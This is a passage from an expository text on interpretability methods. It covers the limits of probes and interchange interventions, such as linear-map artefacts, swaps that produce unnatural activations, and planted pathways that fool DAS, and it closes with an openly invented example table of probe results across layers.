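Linear maps can miss a real nonlinear code, while unrestricted maps can confirm any hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and the earlier debate about probes didn't settle this either. They cite several proposals from that debate, including Hewitt and Liang's control for memorisation (2019) and Voita and Titov's method (2020), which uses minimum description length to penalise complex probes.

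### What limits on the map can achieve

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes how much follows from it. On its account, whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a class of allowed maps. If the class is unlimited, nearly every network implements every algorithm, and the paper accepts this for a minimal notion of implementation. But a good *explanation* must also predict what the network does with new inputs. For example, suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child uses the general algorithm, the child should also succeed with arrows.

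By this standard, the map that failed on new names explains little about how Pythia handles names in general. The paper doesn't require linear maps, and predicts that the right restriction will differ between systems and tasks. But it cites some support for them from Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear maps to predict how models behave on variants of a task.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't rule out artefacts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network. For example, a layer might have two units. The first, $n$, sets the number of the next verb, with −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". The second, $g$, encodes the subject's gender, with −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. All subjects are singular, so $n = -1$.

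In the coordinates $(g,\ n-g)$, a sentence about a man is $(-1, 0)$ and one about a woman is $(1, -2)$. Replacing the first coordinate of the man's sentence with that of the woman's gives $(1, 0)$. This converts back to $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, so the network now produces "are". Gender appears to control the number of the verb only because of the choice of coordinates. With rotated coordinates, a swap in this example can raise $n$ by at most 1, from $-1$ to $0$, which is the boundary between the two verbs.

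Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced this effect in a real model, Pythia-1B. They used a map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear function to two of the new coordinates. This map was much more effective than a rotation alone at making the subject's gender change the verb's number. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, a rotation can create such a feature.

A more plausible artefact comes from testing whether Llama-3.1-8B uses a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations couldn't find this variable, but the slightly richer map could. Removing the plane that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% after removing random planes. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't add numbers this way, but it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a removed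 part. The same method could also link the carry to adding amounts other than ten, which makes no arithmetical sense.

False hypotheses, such as that gender determines verb number, can serve as controls, as random labels do for probes. If the same kind of map can also be used to confirm a false hypothesis, its success on a more sensible one is weak evidence. The geometry provides another check. In ordinary agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, a single direction can both separate the inputs and change the output, whereas in a false case the direction that changes the output is perpendicular to the one that separates the inputs.

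Another risk is that a swap creates activations that no real input would produce. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the activations of a class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. The swap on Code B avoids the problem because it gives exactly the activations of an existing picture. Where a suitable input exists, a researcher can compare its activations with the swapped ones. Grant and colleagues also added a term to DAS training that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the difference without lowering accuracy.

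Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often DAS succeeds through the wrong pathway by planting extra pathways in four language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. On a task with gendered pronouns, most kinds of planted pathway supplied more than half of the decisive signal in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. Liu and Chen couldn't identify these cases from the distance between a swapped state and its nearest natural neighbour.

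A better test restricts later units to their natural range and checks whether the effect survives, though it is unreliable for pathways that stay within that range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on activity outside the natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes of one restricted version of DAS on verb agreement depended on such activity. Optimised swaps are therefore good at exploiting a false pathway when one exists, but such pathways don't seem to be common in every model.

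These results limit what "kept in an unnatural basis" can mean. The phrase has definite content if the researcher chooses a family of maps in advance, such as rotations or polynomials with a few terms, and maps from that family fail to fit untrained networks and false hypotheses. If any invertible function counts as a change of basis, the phrase applies to every layer that gives different inputs different activations, and means only that the layer hasn't lost the information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable lies. The claim therefore also has to specify the directions or units involved.

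### From results to readings

The table combines the tests. The old probe comes unchanged from an earlier layer, while the refitted probe is trained afresh on examples from every context. The transferred probe is trained on one context at the current layer and tested on another. The nonlinear probe is small, and all the probes have passed the controls. The intervention swaps the content between inputs, using a rotation unless otherwise noted in the table.

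| Reading | Old probe | Refitted probe | Probe transferred across contexts | Nonlinear probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | works | works | works | works | works along the old direction |
| Drifted | fails | works | works | works | works along a new direction |
| Context-bound | either | works | fails | works | works within a context, may fail between contexts |
| Nonlinear | fails | fails | fails | works | fails between contexts, works with a restricted nonlinear map |
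| Present but unused | either | works | either | works | no effect on the output |
| Lost | fails | fails | fails | fails | no effect on the output |

The last two readings are the hardest to establish. A swap may have no effect because the network holds a second copy at another token position, and a nonlinear probe may fail because it needs more data.

The following profile is invented. A six-layer network without long skip connections outputs the shape and position of an object, and the content is the shape. The old probe comes from layer 1, and each probe would score 50% by guessing. The swaps use only pairs of pictures that differ in both shape and position, so a swap with no effect scores 0%. All values are percentages.

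| Layer | Old probe | Refitted probe | Transferred probe | Nonlinear probe | Intervention with a rotation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 90 | starting point |
| 2 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 91 | unchanged |
| 3 | 57 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 92 | drifted |
| 4 | 55 | 94 | 31 | 95 | 34 | context-bound |
| 5 | 51 | 62 | 8 | 94 | 5 | nonlinear |
| 6 | 52 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 95 | drifted |

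With the old probe alone, a researcher would conclude that the shape had nearly disappeared by layer 3. With refitted linear probes, the researcher would avoid that mistake but miss the change at layer 4 and see an apparent loss at layer 5. The shape was not lost there, because layer 6 receives only the state of layer 5, and a linear probe reads the shape from layer 6 almost perfectly. The transferred probe scores 8% at layer 5, far below chance, so the shape direction reverses when the object moves, as in Code D. The nonlinear probe at layer 5 is unlikely to be computing something the network hasn't computed yet, because layer 4 still held the shape in linear form.

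The interpretation of layer 5 also needs a successful intervention to support it. Suppose a small nonlinear map raises the swap's score from 5% to 88% on objects held out from the map's training, while the same kind of map reaches only 6% on an untrained copy of the network. That would support the claim that the network uses a nonlinear code. If the map also reached 85% on the untrained copy, the 88% would not be evidence about the trained network.
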